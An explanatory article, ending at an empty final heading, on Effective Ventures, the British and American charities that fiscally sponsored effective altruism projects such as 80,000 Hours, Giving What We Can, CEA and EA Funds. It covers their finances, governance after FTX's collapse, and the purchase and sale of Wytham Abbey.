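# The projects hosted by Effective Ventures

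## What Effective Ventures was and how it hosted projects

Effective Ventures (EV) is the shared name of two affiliated charities, one British and one American, that served as the legal entities for about a dozen projects of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Members of the movement use evidence and reason to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. They donate and choose careers with that aim, and work mainly on extreme poverty, animal welfare and humanity's long-run future.

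Several of the movement's best-known organisations, including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, were projects of EV for years. Each had its own name, website, staff and director, and many people took it for a separate charity. But it was not a separate legal entity, so EV held its money, employed its staff and signed its contracts. In late 2023, the boards of both EV charities decided to make every project independent. A year earlier, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation had funded EV, had gone bankrupt. By the time of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), most of the projects had gone, and the trustees expected the British charity to wind down in 2026 or later.

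### Fiscal sponsorship

In this arrangement, known as fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives money, employs staff and signs contracts for a project that is not itself a charity. The project does not have to register or have its own auditor, payroll or board.

When a donor gave to a named project at EV, the money went to one of the two charities, because the project could not own anything. The charity held the money as restricted funds, which a charity may spend only on the purpose the donor gave them for. The accountants kept a separate fund for each project, as the notes to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* show, and charged the project's costs to that fund. EV hired the staff, rented the offices and signed the necessary documents. The project's director decided what the staff should work on, within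 a budget and the powers the board had delegated, but the board remained legally responsible for everything.

EV divided the cost of its central services among the projects, allocating the cost of central staff by the time they spent on each. In the financial year to June 2023 (FY23), these support costs made up £7.5 million of the £55 million that the British charity spent on charitable activities. A grant from one hosted project to another could stay within the same charity. When EA Funds, a grantmaking project, gave about £160,000 that year towards travel to conferences run by another project, the accountants moved the money from one fund to another.

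People disagreed about how much independence this left the projects. Jeff Kaufman's *CEA Disambiguation* (2022), posted on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, is a short history of the group's names. One reader replied that there was really only one organisation, because a single board made the decisions, and that any complaint about a project was therefore a complaint about EV. Kaufman answered that the head of a project was closer in independence to a chief executive than to a department head, so it made little sense to think worse of one project's leaders for what another project had done. The reader was right about the law, but Kaufman's answer better describes daily practice. Other readers doubted, though, that project directors were quite that independent, since they left finance, legal work and personnel policy to the host.

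Rebecca Kagan, then a member of the American board, said in early 2023 that a serious strategic or tactical mistake inside a project reflected on the project's leader. She said it could also reflect on the board, which might have picked the wrong leader or supervised them too little.

### Why there were two charities

*Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, which Effective Ventures Foundation's boards published in January 2023, explains that Effective Ventures had both a British and an American charity because countries generally grant tax relief only on gifts to charities established under their own law. Suppose that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, has staff in both countries. If a British taxpayer gives it £1,000, the British charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) or EV UK, receives the gift and reclaims £250 of income tax through the Gift Aid scheme, so the 80,000 Hours fund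 at EV UK grows by £1,250. If an American gives $1,000, the money goes to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, or EV US, and the donor can claim an American tax deduction. That deduction would ordinarily be unavailable if there were only a British charity. EV UK pays the project's British staff and EV US pays the American staff.

A project's money and staff could be divided differently between the UK and the US, leaving it with enough dollars but too few pounds. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) recorded an exchange in FY23 that addressed this problem. With the donor's permission, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a larger project, transferred £2,025,000 of its UK funds to 80,000 Hours, and 80,000 Hours transferred the same amount to CEA from its funds at EV US. Neither project gained or lost money overall, and 80,000 Hours could pay its UK costs for longer without moving money between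 the two countries. CEA made the same kind of exchange, for £1,316,240, with the Forethought Foundation, a research project.

Because the two charities had separate accounts, one could end up paying for a project whose funding the other held. This happened with the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students. EV US had received all the fellowship's funding, but both charities spent money on it. When FTX collapsed, EV US ring-fenced what remained, and EV UK was left with a £1.4 million shortfall, which it covered from its unrestricted funds.

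### One name for two things

In 2011, effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours. Both wanted legal status, so their founders created an umbrella organisation and called it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also gave the movement its name. According to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, the company was formed on 23 February 2012 and registered as a charity on 20 November that year. Some accounts therefore put the founding in 2012.

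The umbrella organisation soon took on work of its own: conferences, support for local groups, the EA Forum, and a team that dealt with interpersonal problems in the community. According to Kaufman, the people doing this work became a separate organisation, also called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The name became more confusing with each new project, because "CEA" could mean either the community organisation that ran conferences or the umbrella that included 80,000 Hours.

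The British charity changed its legal name to Effective Ventures Foundation on 17 August 2022. The public learned of the change in September from a notice mainly about something else, and readers had to ask whether the community organisation was also changing its name, which it was not. The name Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has since referred only to the project that supports the EA community. The boards later compared the change to Google's creation of Alphabet, and Effective Ventures Foundation conceded that the first announcement had been unclear about both the names and the legal structure. The American charity, until then called Centre for Effective Altruism USA, also changed its name, and the British one added "(UK)" to its name in February 2023.

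The relationship between the two charities was changing at the same time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021), issued under the umbrella's old name, describes the American charity as a subsidiary of the British one. The trustees left its figures out of that year's accounts but promised to review the matter, and they included the figures a year later. EV UK was the sole member of EV US, and in a company without shareholders, members hold much of the power that shareholders would have. EV UK gave up its membership in December 2022, making the two charities legally independent. Each had its own board and soon its own chief executive, and a written affiliation agreement governed how they worked together. EV UK's FY23 accounts excluded EV US from 1 July 2022, although EV UK controlled it until 7 December, and the auditor qualified its opinion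 on the accounts for that reason alone.

"Effective Ventures" is an umbrella term for two separate legal entities, according to *EV's Structure and Charitable Status* on the group's website. It has never been the name of a single organisation.

### EV Ops

The hosting team started as two people who handled operations at CEA. They soon did the same work for four other projects (Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, Forethought and EA Funds), and later for newer and smaller ones. By the end of 2021 the team was doing so much work for other projects that it made little sense to keep it inside CEA, and it became a relatively independent unit within the group. It went by several names for some months, including "the CEA Operations team", and settled on EV Operations, or EV Ops, in September 2022.

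By then it had six teams and offered finance, legal, hiring and office services. It had spent most of the year expanding so that it could take on more projects, and it was still inviting applications but warned that it was nearly full. Besides established projects, it supported what it called Special Projects, ventures of one or two people that might later become organisations.

### What EV hosted in November 2022

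When FTX failed in November 2022, EV was the legal sponsor of eleven named projects and of three individuals doing independent research.

| Project | Work in brief | Hosting charity |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice and research | Both |
| Asterisk | Quarterly magazine | EV US |
| BlueDot Impact | Online courses | EV UK |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Support for the EA community | Both |
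| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research on AI policy | Both, mainly EV UK |
| EA Funds | Grants to small and early-stage projects | Both |
| Forethought Foundation | Research on global priorities | Mainly EV UK |
| Giving What We Can | Giving pledge and donation platform | Both |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to large donors | Both |
| Non-Trivial | Programme for teenagers | EV UK |
| Wytham Abbey | Conference venue near Oxford | EV UK |

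Six of the eleven projects had joined or started since July 2021: the Centre for the Governance of AI, Longview, Non-Trivial, Asterisk, Wytham Abbey and BlueDot Impact. The combined income of the two charities also rose, from £43.5 million in the year to June 2021 to £138.4 million in the year to June 2022 (FY22), according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022).

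EV UK did not count the Future of Humanity Institute or the Global Priorities Institute among its projects, though people often grouped them together. Both institutes were research centres of the University of Oxford. EV UK shared premises with them and held some funds on their behalf.

Other projects had left or closed. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, began in 2012 as a division of 80,000 Hours under the name Effective Animal Activism. It left the following year by merging with an American charity, Justice for Animals. EA Ventures was part of an outreach initiative of CEA and tested whether signalling that funding was available would lead people to start new organisations. It evaluated applicants and introduced the good ones to a network of more than twenty funders. By the end of 2015 it had received around 100 applications and helped to move about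 $100,000, and it closed in 2016. The EA Forum's topic page *EA Ventures* gives the launch date as February 2016, but the project was already active in 2015, so it probably launched in February 2015.

A few more projects appear briefly in the accounts. A fund for a Longtermist Entrepreneurship project was inactive by 2023. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Atlas Fellowship, a scheme for young people, became an independent entity during FY23. Project Solve, also for young people, shut down after it lost its only source of funding when FTX collapsed.

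### Weak points by 2022

EV had outgrown the way it was run. Neither charity had a chief executive, and the head of every project reported directly to a board. The trustees of EV UK were unpaid. They gave EV more time than trustees usually give a charity, but they had so many projects to oversee that each got little supervision. There was no formal scheme setting out which powers the board delegated, and to whom, until early 2023.

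The group's one in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered every project that operated in Britain. EV US had no full-time counterpart. EV UK's average number of support staff rose only from 13 in FY22 to 16 in FY23, while the number working on charitable activities rose from 36 to 86. Spending on support more than tripled over the same period, a good part of it on contractors and professional fees.

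EV had no policy for what to do if one project endangered the others by taking a reckless risk, attracting bad publicity or running out of money. It also did not tell projects, when they joined, how much risk the group as a whole was prepared to take. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect using unrestricted funds that nobody had allotted to them. EV UK had also expected FTX money for a property that provided accommodation in Oxford. It never received the money, and by June 2023 the property's fund had a deficit of £133,627.

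EV UK had less money to fall back on than its accounts had suggested. Because CEA and EA Funds had developed as the umbrella organisation's own activities, EV UK long counted their general balances among its free reserves, the money it could spend as it saw fit. In FY23 it reclassified those balances as restricted. Free reserves fell from £11.8 million to £1.6 million that year, though part of the fall came from covering deficits such as that of Atlas.

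People who worked for funders also sat on the boards. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was EV's largest funder and supplied roughly two thirds of EV UK's income in FY22 and FY23. Claire Zabel, a trustee of EV UK, was a programme director at Open Philanthropy and, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), had significant influence over some of its grants to the hosted projects. Nick Beckstead, who sat on both boards, was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation.

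Some of the readers who replied to Kaufman in late 2022 objected that five trustees, one of them almost unknown to the community, held power over a large part of the movement. Others thought the trustees had too little control, since a board responsible for a dozen autonomous projects can hardly hold any of them to account. One reader pointed out that giving each project its own board would address both complaints. The second complaint seems better founded, because the trustees had to divide their time among so many projects.

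The boards were aware of the problem. They had simplified EV UK's articles early in 2022 to speed up decisions, and EV UK planned a review of its governance and board composition for the last quarter of that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy in the middle of that quarter.

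## The four community organisations: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, CEA and EA Funds

Four of the eleven projects that EV hosted when FTX failed had grown out of one another. Giving What We Can gave rise to 80,000 Hours, and the two founded the umbrella organisation. Some of the umbrella organisation's own activities became CEA, which then launched EA Funds. The four also merged and separated several times, which was fairly easy while the same two charities held all their money and employed all their staff.

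### Giving What We Can

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can (GWWC) in November 2009 with his wife Bernadette Young, who was training as a doctor, and William MacAskill, a fellow philosopher. Ord had read Peter Singer and Thomas Pogge on the duty to give to the poor. The new society asked people to give at least 10% of their income to fight world poverty for the rest of their working lives. GWWC reports that it began with 23 members and had 64 a year later. Volunteers ran it until the summer of 2012, when it hired full-time staff. By then it was part of the umbrella organisation.

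GWWC now calls the promise the 10% Pledge. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* describes it as a public commitment to give a share of one's income or wealth to the organisations that can help others most effectively. It is not legally binding. Pledgers choose the charities themselves, and recording their gifts on a personal dashboard is optional. People who are not ready for a lifetime commitment can take a Trial Pledge of at least 1% for a period they choose. Those who want to give more can choose an income to live on and give away everything above it.

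Giving What We Can's online calculator, *How Rich Am I?*, compares a household's income with the rest of the world's to show people that they can afford to give. It places someone who earns $47,000 a year after tax in the richest 2%. Staff rechecked its figures in November 2026. The calculator comes with a warning that estimates based on tax records and national accounts often rank people in rich countries lower.

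GWWC no longer deals only with poverty and also recommends charities that work on animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Donors can give to these charities through its website. Its researchers assess charity evaluators, such as GiveWell, rather than the charities themselves, and pass on the recommendations of the evaluators they judge best. This suits a research team that amounted to about one full-time person in 2025, but it means that GWWC's advice depends on the quality of the evaluators' work.

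Giving What We Can (GWWC) largely ran itself for its first years under the umbrella organisation. Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) described a "federal" model of five largely autonomous teams and announced that this model was ending. Four of the teams, including GWWC, merged under one management in 2016, while 80,000 Hours stayed separate. GWWC's head from 2017 also had other work at CEA, and later wrote that GWWC had deserved more time and attention.

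In 2020 Centre for Effective Altruism staff and trustees decided to separate GWWC and EA Funds from CEA again. Both focused on donations, while the rest of CEA focused on community engagement, and CEA thought they could achieve more with their own leaders and more staff time. Giving What We Can (2020) introduced Luke Freeman that July as the head who would lead GWWC through the separation, while CEA still provided money and operational support. Freeman stepped down in October 2024, soon after GWWC had left EV, and Giving What We Can (2024) named Sjir Hoeijmakers as interim chief executive, a job he later took permanently.

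Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) reported that membership passed 10,000 in August 2025. In mid-November 2026, its *A powerful community of effective givers* showed 11,476 lifetime pledgers in 122 countries and another 1,819 people on trial pledges. The two groups together had given $396 million.

GWWC's long-term goal is a million pledgers giving $3 billion a year, which it hopes to reach by 2040. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reported about 1,100 new 10% Pledges in 2025 and set a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026. It also reported that the core staff had grown from 10 to 16. From August 2025 to November 2026 the pledge counter rose by about 1,200 a year, so GWWC will probably miss the 2026 target unless the end of the year is unusually strong.

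Giving What We Can (GWWC) is uncertain how many pledgers keep their pledge, because it can see the giving of only about 30% of them. It has weak evidence that a large share of the others are not meeting the pledge, and weaker, anecdotal evidence that many do give but never record it. An earlier GWWC evaluation found that average donations per pledger fall over time, mostly because fewer people keep recording significant gifts. GWWC's *2025 Impact evaluation* concluded that people drop away faster than GWWC had thought, but that those who stay give more over time.

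The same evaluation estimated the average pledger's lifetime donations at about $100,000, but counted only $15,000 of that as high-impact giving caused by GWWC. It also estimated that in 2025 GWWC produced $16 million in value for highly effective charities at a cost of $2.3 million to its funders, or $7 for every $1 spent. The steep discount from $100,000 to $15,000 makes the estimate more credible. However, GWWC's own staff calculated it from surveys and models, and it is an average for past spending, so it does not measure what a donor's next dollar would achieve.

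To concentrate on the pledge, Giving What We Can announced in April 2025 that it would retire ten initiatives. Three served people abroad: a Canadian entity that was close to gaining charitable status, a partnership through which Australians could give tax-deductibly, and translations of the website. Three more were community programmes:

- local GWWC groups, each of which received $250 a year;
- Giving Games, workshops in which participants decide together where to donate a small sum;
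- Charity Elections, in which school students vote on which charity receives up to $2,000, and which was on course for about 15,000 votes since 2018.

GWWC also gave up its donor lottery. Donors paid into a common pot, and one donor, drawn with odds proportional to their contribution, decided where all the money went. Sixteen lotteries had allocated $4.7 million. The other three of the ten initiatives GWWC gave up were a type of fund for which it made the grants itself, a plan to evaluate and finance other fundraising organisations, and new licences to use its name. GWWC looked for new homes for several of the ten, and arranged to hand the Giving Games materials to CEA.

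### 80,000 Hours

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in October 2011. It grew out of GWWC and was first called High Impact Careers. Its current name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life. It extended GWWC's question of what people should do with a tenth of their income to their working time.

80,000 Hours' advice begins with the choice of a problem. A problem ranks high if it is large, few people are working on it, and more work would help to solve it. The advice then compares career paths by the good they do immediately, how well they prepare someone to do more later, and how well they fit the person. It counts only the difference a person makes by taking a job. If the next applicant would have done the job almost as well, the person who gets it adds only the small amount of good that the other applicant would not have done.

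Readers can get this advice from the website, from a newsletter that had more than 350,000 subscribers in 2023, and from a podcast that began in 2017. A job board lists openings, and advisers hold one-to-one calls with people planning a career change. The headhunting service suggests candidates to employers for particular posts. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* records 201 headhunting searches between January 2023 and June 2024.

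The main measure of success is the "plan change", a major career decision that someone says they might not have made without 80,000 Hours. In a late 2023 fundraising appeal, 80,000 Hours reported 604 plan changes by the end of 2022 and guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000, since it hears of only a fraction. It valued each at hundreds of thousands of dollars over the person's lifetime.

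These figures depend on people's own judgement of what they would otherwise have done, which nobody can check. Outside evidence supports the broader claim that 80,000 Hours has influenced many people in the movement. In a 2022 survey of the EA community, 58% of respondents named it as important for getting them involved, more than named any other factor. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey ranked it second on a list of influences. But both surveys reached people who were already involved, so they cannot show how many readers ignored the advice or followed it to no effect.

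Some readers of the appeal doubted that 80,000 Hours needed more staff. One pointed out that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, while only one of the key metrics, clicks on job vacancies, had changed much. Another quoted the organisation's review of 2021–22, which had found diminishing returns per staff member. 80,000 Hours replied that total impact can grow while returns diminish, that improvements to its written advice would not show up in hours of website use, and that people change plans one to four years after using the service. These points are true, but they don't show that the extra staff were worth their cost. When a reader asked for evidence, 80,000 Hours answered that much of its data contained personal details or came from analyses it could not share.

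AI has gradually become 80,000 Hours' main subject. In 2023 it listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war among the threats to the long-term future, and it had done 48 headhunts for AI-focused roles at 20 organisations. Niel Bowerman became the permanent chief executive in the year to June 2024. In March 2025, the month it left EV, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. During its last nine months at EV, it also launched a video programme and automated most of its headhunting pipeline, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK).

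The narrower focus makes 80,000 Hours less useful to people who care more about poverty or animals. One reader argued in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which had covered 80% of the budget in question, was paying for the work because it served Open Philanthropy's aims, and that this left a gap for a more general careers service. 80,000 Hours replied that it had been interested in the long-term future before its first Open Philanthropy grant, and that its job board still covered global health and animal welfare. Another organisation, Probably Good, now offers career advice across more causes, and someone who helped set it up said 80,000 Hours had helped a good deal.

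### The Centre for Effective Altruism

CEA took its present form in 2016, when the four teams merged. After GWWC and EA Funds separated from it in 2020, it concentrated on the movement itself by bringing people together, giving them somewhere to discuss ideas and supporting organisers.

CEA's best-known events are the EA Global conferences, which people must apply to attend. The largest so far, in London in 2025, had 1,596 attendees. CEA also supports EAGx conferences, which local organisers run. In the year to June 2025, it launched two series for newcomers, EA Summit and EA Connect. The year before, it cut the cost of its conferences from about $900 to about $600 per attendee.

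In the same year CEA supported more than 100 university groups and gave grants to support the work of 13 organisers of city and national groups. It runs the EA Forum, where engagement stabilised that year after two years of decline. CEA's community health team, which gives advice on norms and interpersonal conflict, advised more than 70 organisers of groups and projects.

In 2024 Zach Robinson, the chief executive, committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach, under which it promotes the general ideas of effective altruism and leaves people to apply them to different causes. The board had been open to other directions during its search for a chief executive. CEA chose to remain general while 80,000 Hours was moving towards a single cause. CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 aimed to restart the community's growth after FTX, improve its reputation and find more sources of funding for it.

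CEA grew faster in 2025 than it had planned, by its own measurements. It sorts the people who use its programmes into tiers by how deeply they are involved, and Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported growth of 20–25% in every tier, against a target of 7.5–10%. Operating costs were $21.8 million, 7% more than in 2024, mostly because CEA took over EA Funds and Trajan House, an office in Oxford. Without those two, costs rose by 0.4%.

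The growth in participation is probably real, since several programmes contributed to it and event attendance is easy to count. But part of it was recovery from two years of moderate decline. CEA also increased the number of EA Summits from three to nine, which would raise total attendance even if interest in each event stayed the same. CEA's conclusion that its cost-effectiveness had probably increased substantially is harder to accept, because attendance does not measure what people went on to do, and CEA itself acknowledged that it needed better evaluation.

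CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66. It appointed 38 people and lost 14, but 13 of the 38 had transferred from EV Ops or EA Funds, so more than half of the net increase came from people who already worked within EV. The operations team grew from 5 to 16 as CEA took over services that EV had provided. In February 2026, CEA was still a project of EV but was preparing for independence.

CEA made less progress on the movement's reputation. It began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and ended with three, fewer than the seven it wanted. Research by Rethink Priorities early in the year suggested that opinion among people who had heard of effective altruism was largely positive and about the same as a year before, though CEA did not take credit for this. For 2026, CEA aimed for growth of 10–15% in each tier of involvement, less than it had achieved in 2025, because it wanted to spend much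 of the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

### EA Funds

CEA founded EA Funds in 2017 for donors who want to support a field but lack the time or knowledge to choose projects within it. EA Funds mainly supports small and early-stage work.

Money given to the Animal Welfare Fund, directly or through GWWC's website, can be used only for that fund's grants. People and organisations apply to the fund, and its managers, most of them part-time contractors, assess the applications and recommend which to support. Other staff check each recommendation for legal and practical problems before the grantee receives the money. EV used to make these checks, and CEA took them over with the merger.

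The four funds cover different causes, and by early 2026 they were in very different condition.

| Fund | What it supports | State in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare Fund | Work against factory farming, and help for other large groups of animals such as wild animals and invertebrates | Growing, with a full-time chair |
| Global Health and Development Fund | Work to improve the lives of people in extreme poverty | Maintenance mode |
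| Long-Term Future Fund | Work to make the long-run future go well | Maintenance mode; CEA expected to relaunch it with a new scope and name |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Projects that support the EA community | Maintenance mode |

The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Under Karolina Sarek, its full-time chair, it published a three-year strategy and began seeking out projects as well as waiting for applications. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) described the other three funds, which did not yet have their own leaders, as being in "maintenance mode". Loic Watine, formerly of the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, became director of EA Funds in January 2026, and in April CEA advertised for a head of the Infrastructure Fund.

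CEA regards the Animal Welfare Fund as proof of what the other funds could do with full-time chairs. The comparison offers some support for this, but it rests on one fund's success in one year, and donors to animal charities may differ from other donors. The vacancies were also a long-standing problem, since EA Funds had already set out to hire a full-time chair for the Long-Term Future Fund in the year to June 2024.

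EA Funds rejoined CEA on 1 July 2025. The two had planned to merge when they left EV, but the exit took longer than expected, so they became one project inside EV. To prepare for the change, they processed no new grant recommendations in June and July.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gives strategic and practical reasons for the merger. CEA wanted to raise more money for the movement and make it less dependent on one funder, and EA Funds already had donors and a grantmaking system. EA Funds was poorly equipped to operate on its own. It had a turnover of at least $10 million and made grants in many countries under complicated rules, but it had only two full-time employees and relied on EV for most of its operations. Merging also meant the two needed only one set of new legal entities.

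The practical case for the merger is more convincing, since an independent EA Funds would have needed to build a finance and legal team almost from scratch. CEA had separated from EA Funds in 2020 so that each could focus on fewer things, and partly to avoid repeating operational mistakes. CEA argued that it now had the staff and systems it lacked then, but conceded that the merger would again reduce its focus somewhat.

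There was also a conflict of interest, because an organisation that wants to compete with CEA's events, groups or other programmes might now have to ask a part of CEA for a grant. CEA admitted that fund managers might favour its interests in ways it could not entirely prevent. It promised that EA Funds would not pay CEA's operating costs, and that money given to one fund would never move to another or to CEA's own programmes. Those rules protect donors, but they do not help a competitor whose application fails. CEA responded to that problem mainly by stating its intentions and welcoming other grantmakers.

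## The later projects: research, teaching, donor advice, a magazine and Wytham Abbey

The other seven projects that EV hosted in November 2022 had narrower aims than the four community organisations. All but Forethought had joined recently, when the movement had plenty of money.

### Research on AI and the long-run future

William MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation around 2018 to promote global priorities research, the academic study of how to use scarce resources to improve the world as much as possible. Forethought supported researchers and publicised the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism. In FY23 it promoted the paperback and new translations of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism, and found opportunities for public figures to discuss such ideas in the media.

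In the year to June 2024 (FY24), Forethought chose a much narrower subject: how to manage a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It hired a new executive director and drafted a research agenda. The following year (FY25), before leaving EV, it recruited three more people and prepared the paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), defined the field it would work in. An intelligence explosion is a period of sharply accelerating progress in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in the paper that AI could compress a century of technological change into about a decade, leaving institutions little time to respond. Forethought also prepared papers on how such an explosion might unfold, precedents for governing advanced AI internationally,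 and AI tools that could help people cope with rapid change.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It left the university in 2021 and joined EV in FY22, when EV UK received £2.8 million for it. GovAI tries to help governments, companies and other institutions make better decisions about developing and using AI. In 2023 it released about 53 publications, reports and working papers, and its staff were closely involved with the British government's AI summit. GovAI released about 24 in 2024, but citations of its research rose from just under 1,800 to over 2,100. Citations usually lag behind publication, so the 2024 figure may not yet have reflected the lower output.

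GovAI also trains people for careers in AI policy through summer and winter fellowships. It hosted 30 fellows in FY23 and 39 in 2024. Applications rose much faster. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reported roughly 300 for winter 2024 and more than 1,500 for winter 2025. GovAI recruited 18 fellows for the earlier programme and expected about 30 for the later one, so an applicant's chance of a place fell from about 6% to 2%. The general growth of interest in AI policy probably explains part of the rise in applications.

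### Courses and fellowships

BlueDot Impact grew out of courses on AI safety that effective altruism organisers ran in Cambridge. It builds online courses for people who want to work on some of the world's most pressing problems. EV UK's trustees listed it among the projects that started in FY22, but its fund was empty on 1 July 2022 and received its first money, £499,682, during FY23. It therefore probably joined in the second half of 2022.

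Non-trivial runs an online fellowship for talented teenagers who want to start working on major global problems. Peter McIntyre, formerly of 80,000 Hours, founded the project, and EV UK received £823,175 for it in FY22. In FY23 Non-trivial reported more than 25,000 applicants and over 100 fellows in each cohort. It also reported that participants scored higher on its admissions tests than the average Harvard undergraduate. The trustees relayed this claim but gave no details of the comparison.

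For FY25, Non-trivial decided to prioritise improving the programme over growth. It attracted nearly 7,000 applications that year before leaving EV in April, and ran two research courses for about 600 participants in total. It recruited partly through partnerships with competitions such as the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad.

EV also hosted the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) recorded spending £652,409 on it in FY22 and £751,250 in FY23. Older versions of Wikipedia's article on EV include the fellowship, but Zach Robinson's 2024 list of the projects that EV hosted when FTX failed does not. Robinson may have left it out because it became independent during FY23, though the separation was probably incomplete in November 2022, when EV US still held the fellowship's money.

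### Longview and Asterisk

Natalie Cargill, a former barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy, which joined EV in FY22. Longview advises wealthy donors, especially those who want to reduce existential and catastrophic risks, which threaten humanity's survival or very large numbers of people. It researches and recommends grants, and holds events where donors can meet experts.

A host could also cover a project's spending until its income arrived, as EV UK did for Longview's fund. EV UK charged almost £2 million of spending to the fund in FY22 but credited it with only £2,172 of income. The fund received another £2.9 million in FY23, which covered the deficit.

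Asterisk is a quarterly magazine that started in 2022 under the editor Clara Collier. It publishes articles for general readers on subjects such as AI, pandemics, science and economic development. EV US hosted it, but EV UK paid some of its costs and was owed £95,118 by June 2023. EV US later repaid this with a grant.

### Why EV bought a manor house

Wytham Abbey is a manor house about three miles west of Oxford, built at various times between about 1500 and 1830. It has the highest grade of legal protection for historic buildings in England. Zoopla's *27 bed detached house for sale* lists it at about 27,000 square feet, with 23 acres of grounds. EV UK bought it on 1 April 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences.

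Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a trustee, developed the idea and raised the money. His model was Oberwolfach, a German centre where mathematicians stay together for workshops while staff handle the practical arrangements. He wanted a similar place for people working out which problems matter most. He and his colleagues visited three country houses, including Wytham Abbey, with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford. The other two were cheaper, at about £6 million and £9 million, but needed work that would have cost millions and probably taken years. Wytham also had several common rooms that could each hold more than 40 people.

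Almost all the money came from Open Philanthropy, and none from FTX. Claire Zabel, who assessed the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained the decision in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*, a discussion on the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, when it was looking for more ways to spend on reducing existential risk. It had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work and found that events had strongly influenced many of them. Zabel's team expected to recover most of the price if EV resold the house. It therefore estimated the net cost in the low millions and was inclined to approve the project.

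Many members of the movement first learned of the purchase from social media in late 2022. The person who started the discussion was shocked, and feared that a movement with so much money would find reasons to spend it lavishly on itself. Other critics said that 30 people can meet in an office, and that a charity dedicated to cost-effectiveness should have published its calculations. Cotton-Barratt had meant to announce the venue once it was ready to accept applications from event organisers.

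Defenders of the purchase replied that EV would save the cost of renting venues and would still own a valuable building. Cotton-Barratt estimated that, for events that would have happened anyway, the purchase would bring somewhere between a moderate saving and a small extra cost. He thought the greater benefit would come from workshops that nobody would otherwise have held.

The accounts make the argument about rent look weak. Wytham hosted about 30 events in FY23 and about 20 in FY24, half the 40 planned for that year. Over the two years, EV UK charged £3.1 million to the project's funds, including staff, repairs and depreciation, or about £62,000 per event. One reader guessed that four nights' accommodation in Oxford for 25 people would cost about $20,000. Meals and meeting rooms would add to that, and some of the repairs would have served later events, but the gap is large. The project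 could still have been worthwhile if the venue made events much better or made new ones possible, which is harder to measure.

Some readers also objected that Zabel, as an EV trustee, should not have assessed the grant. One with long experience of charity fundraising was astonished that nobody else at Open Philanthropy had assessed it. Another replied that Zabel gained nothing personally, and that Open Philanthropy benefited from having an investigator who knew the charity well. That makes corruption unlikely, but there was still a problem because Cotton-Barratt was also a trustee, so two members of a small board had helped to arrange a purchase that the board had to approve.

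### The decision to close

Open Philanthropy had agreed with EV in advance that it could ask for a sale if the venue did not prove cost-effective enough. It asked in early 2024, and in March EV's board decided to close the project and sell the house. EV said in its post *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that the project's money would run out at the end of April.

Max Daniel, who did Open Philanthropy's evaluation, described it in a reply to that post. He counted the savings on events that would have happened anyway, the value of events that happened only because of Wytham, and any improvement in quality. The venue's past running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for these benefits. Wytham would have easily met the lower standard that Open Philanthropy used before FTX collapsed. Daniel also considered whether lower costs or better events could change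 the result, and found this less clear. He concluded, too, that the money tied up in the house could do more good elsewhere.

Oliver Habryka, who ran a conference venue in California, suspected that Open Philanthropy and EV mainly wanted to protect their reputations. He predicted that the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss, and thought EV should keep using it in the meantime. He had some reason for suspicion, because Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had said he regretted not objecting to the original grant, since the "effective altruist castle" had become a symbol of hypocrisy and harmed people who had nothing to do with it.

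Daniel replied that publicity was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three. He said it mattered mainly because some organisers might avoid a controversial venue. He conceded that Open Philanthropy's leaders would probably have given a favourable recommendation more scrutiny than usual. His account is the best evidence available, since he did the analysis, and it suggests that reputation influenced the decision but was not the main reason for it.

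### The sale and the £8.6 million loss

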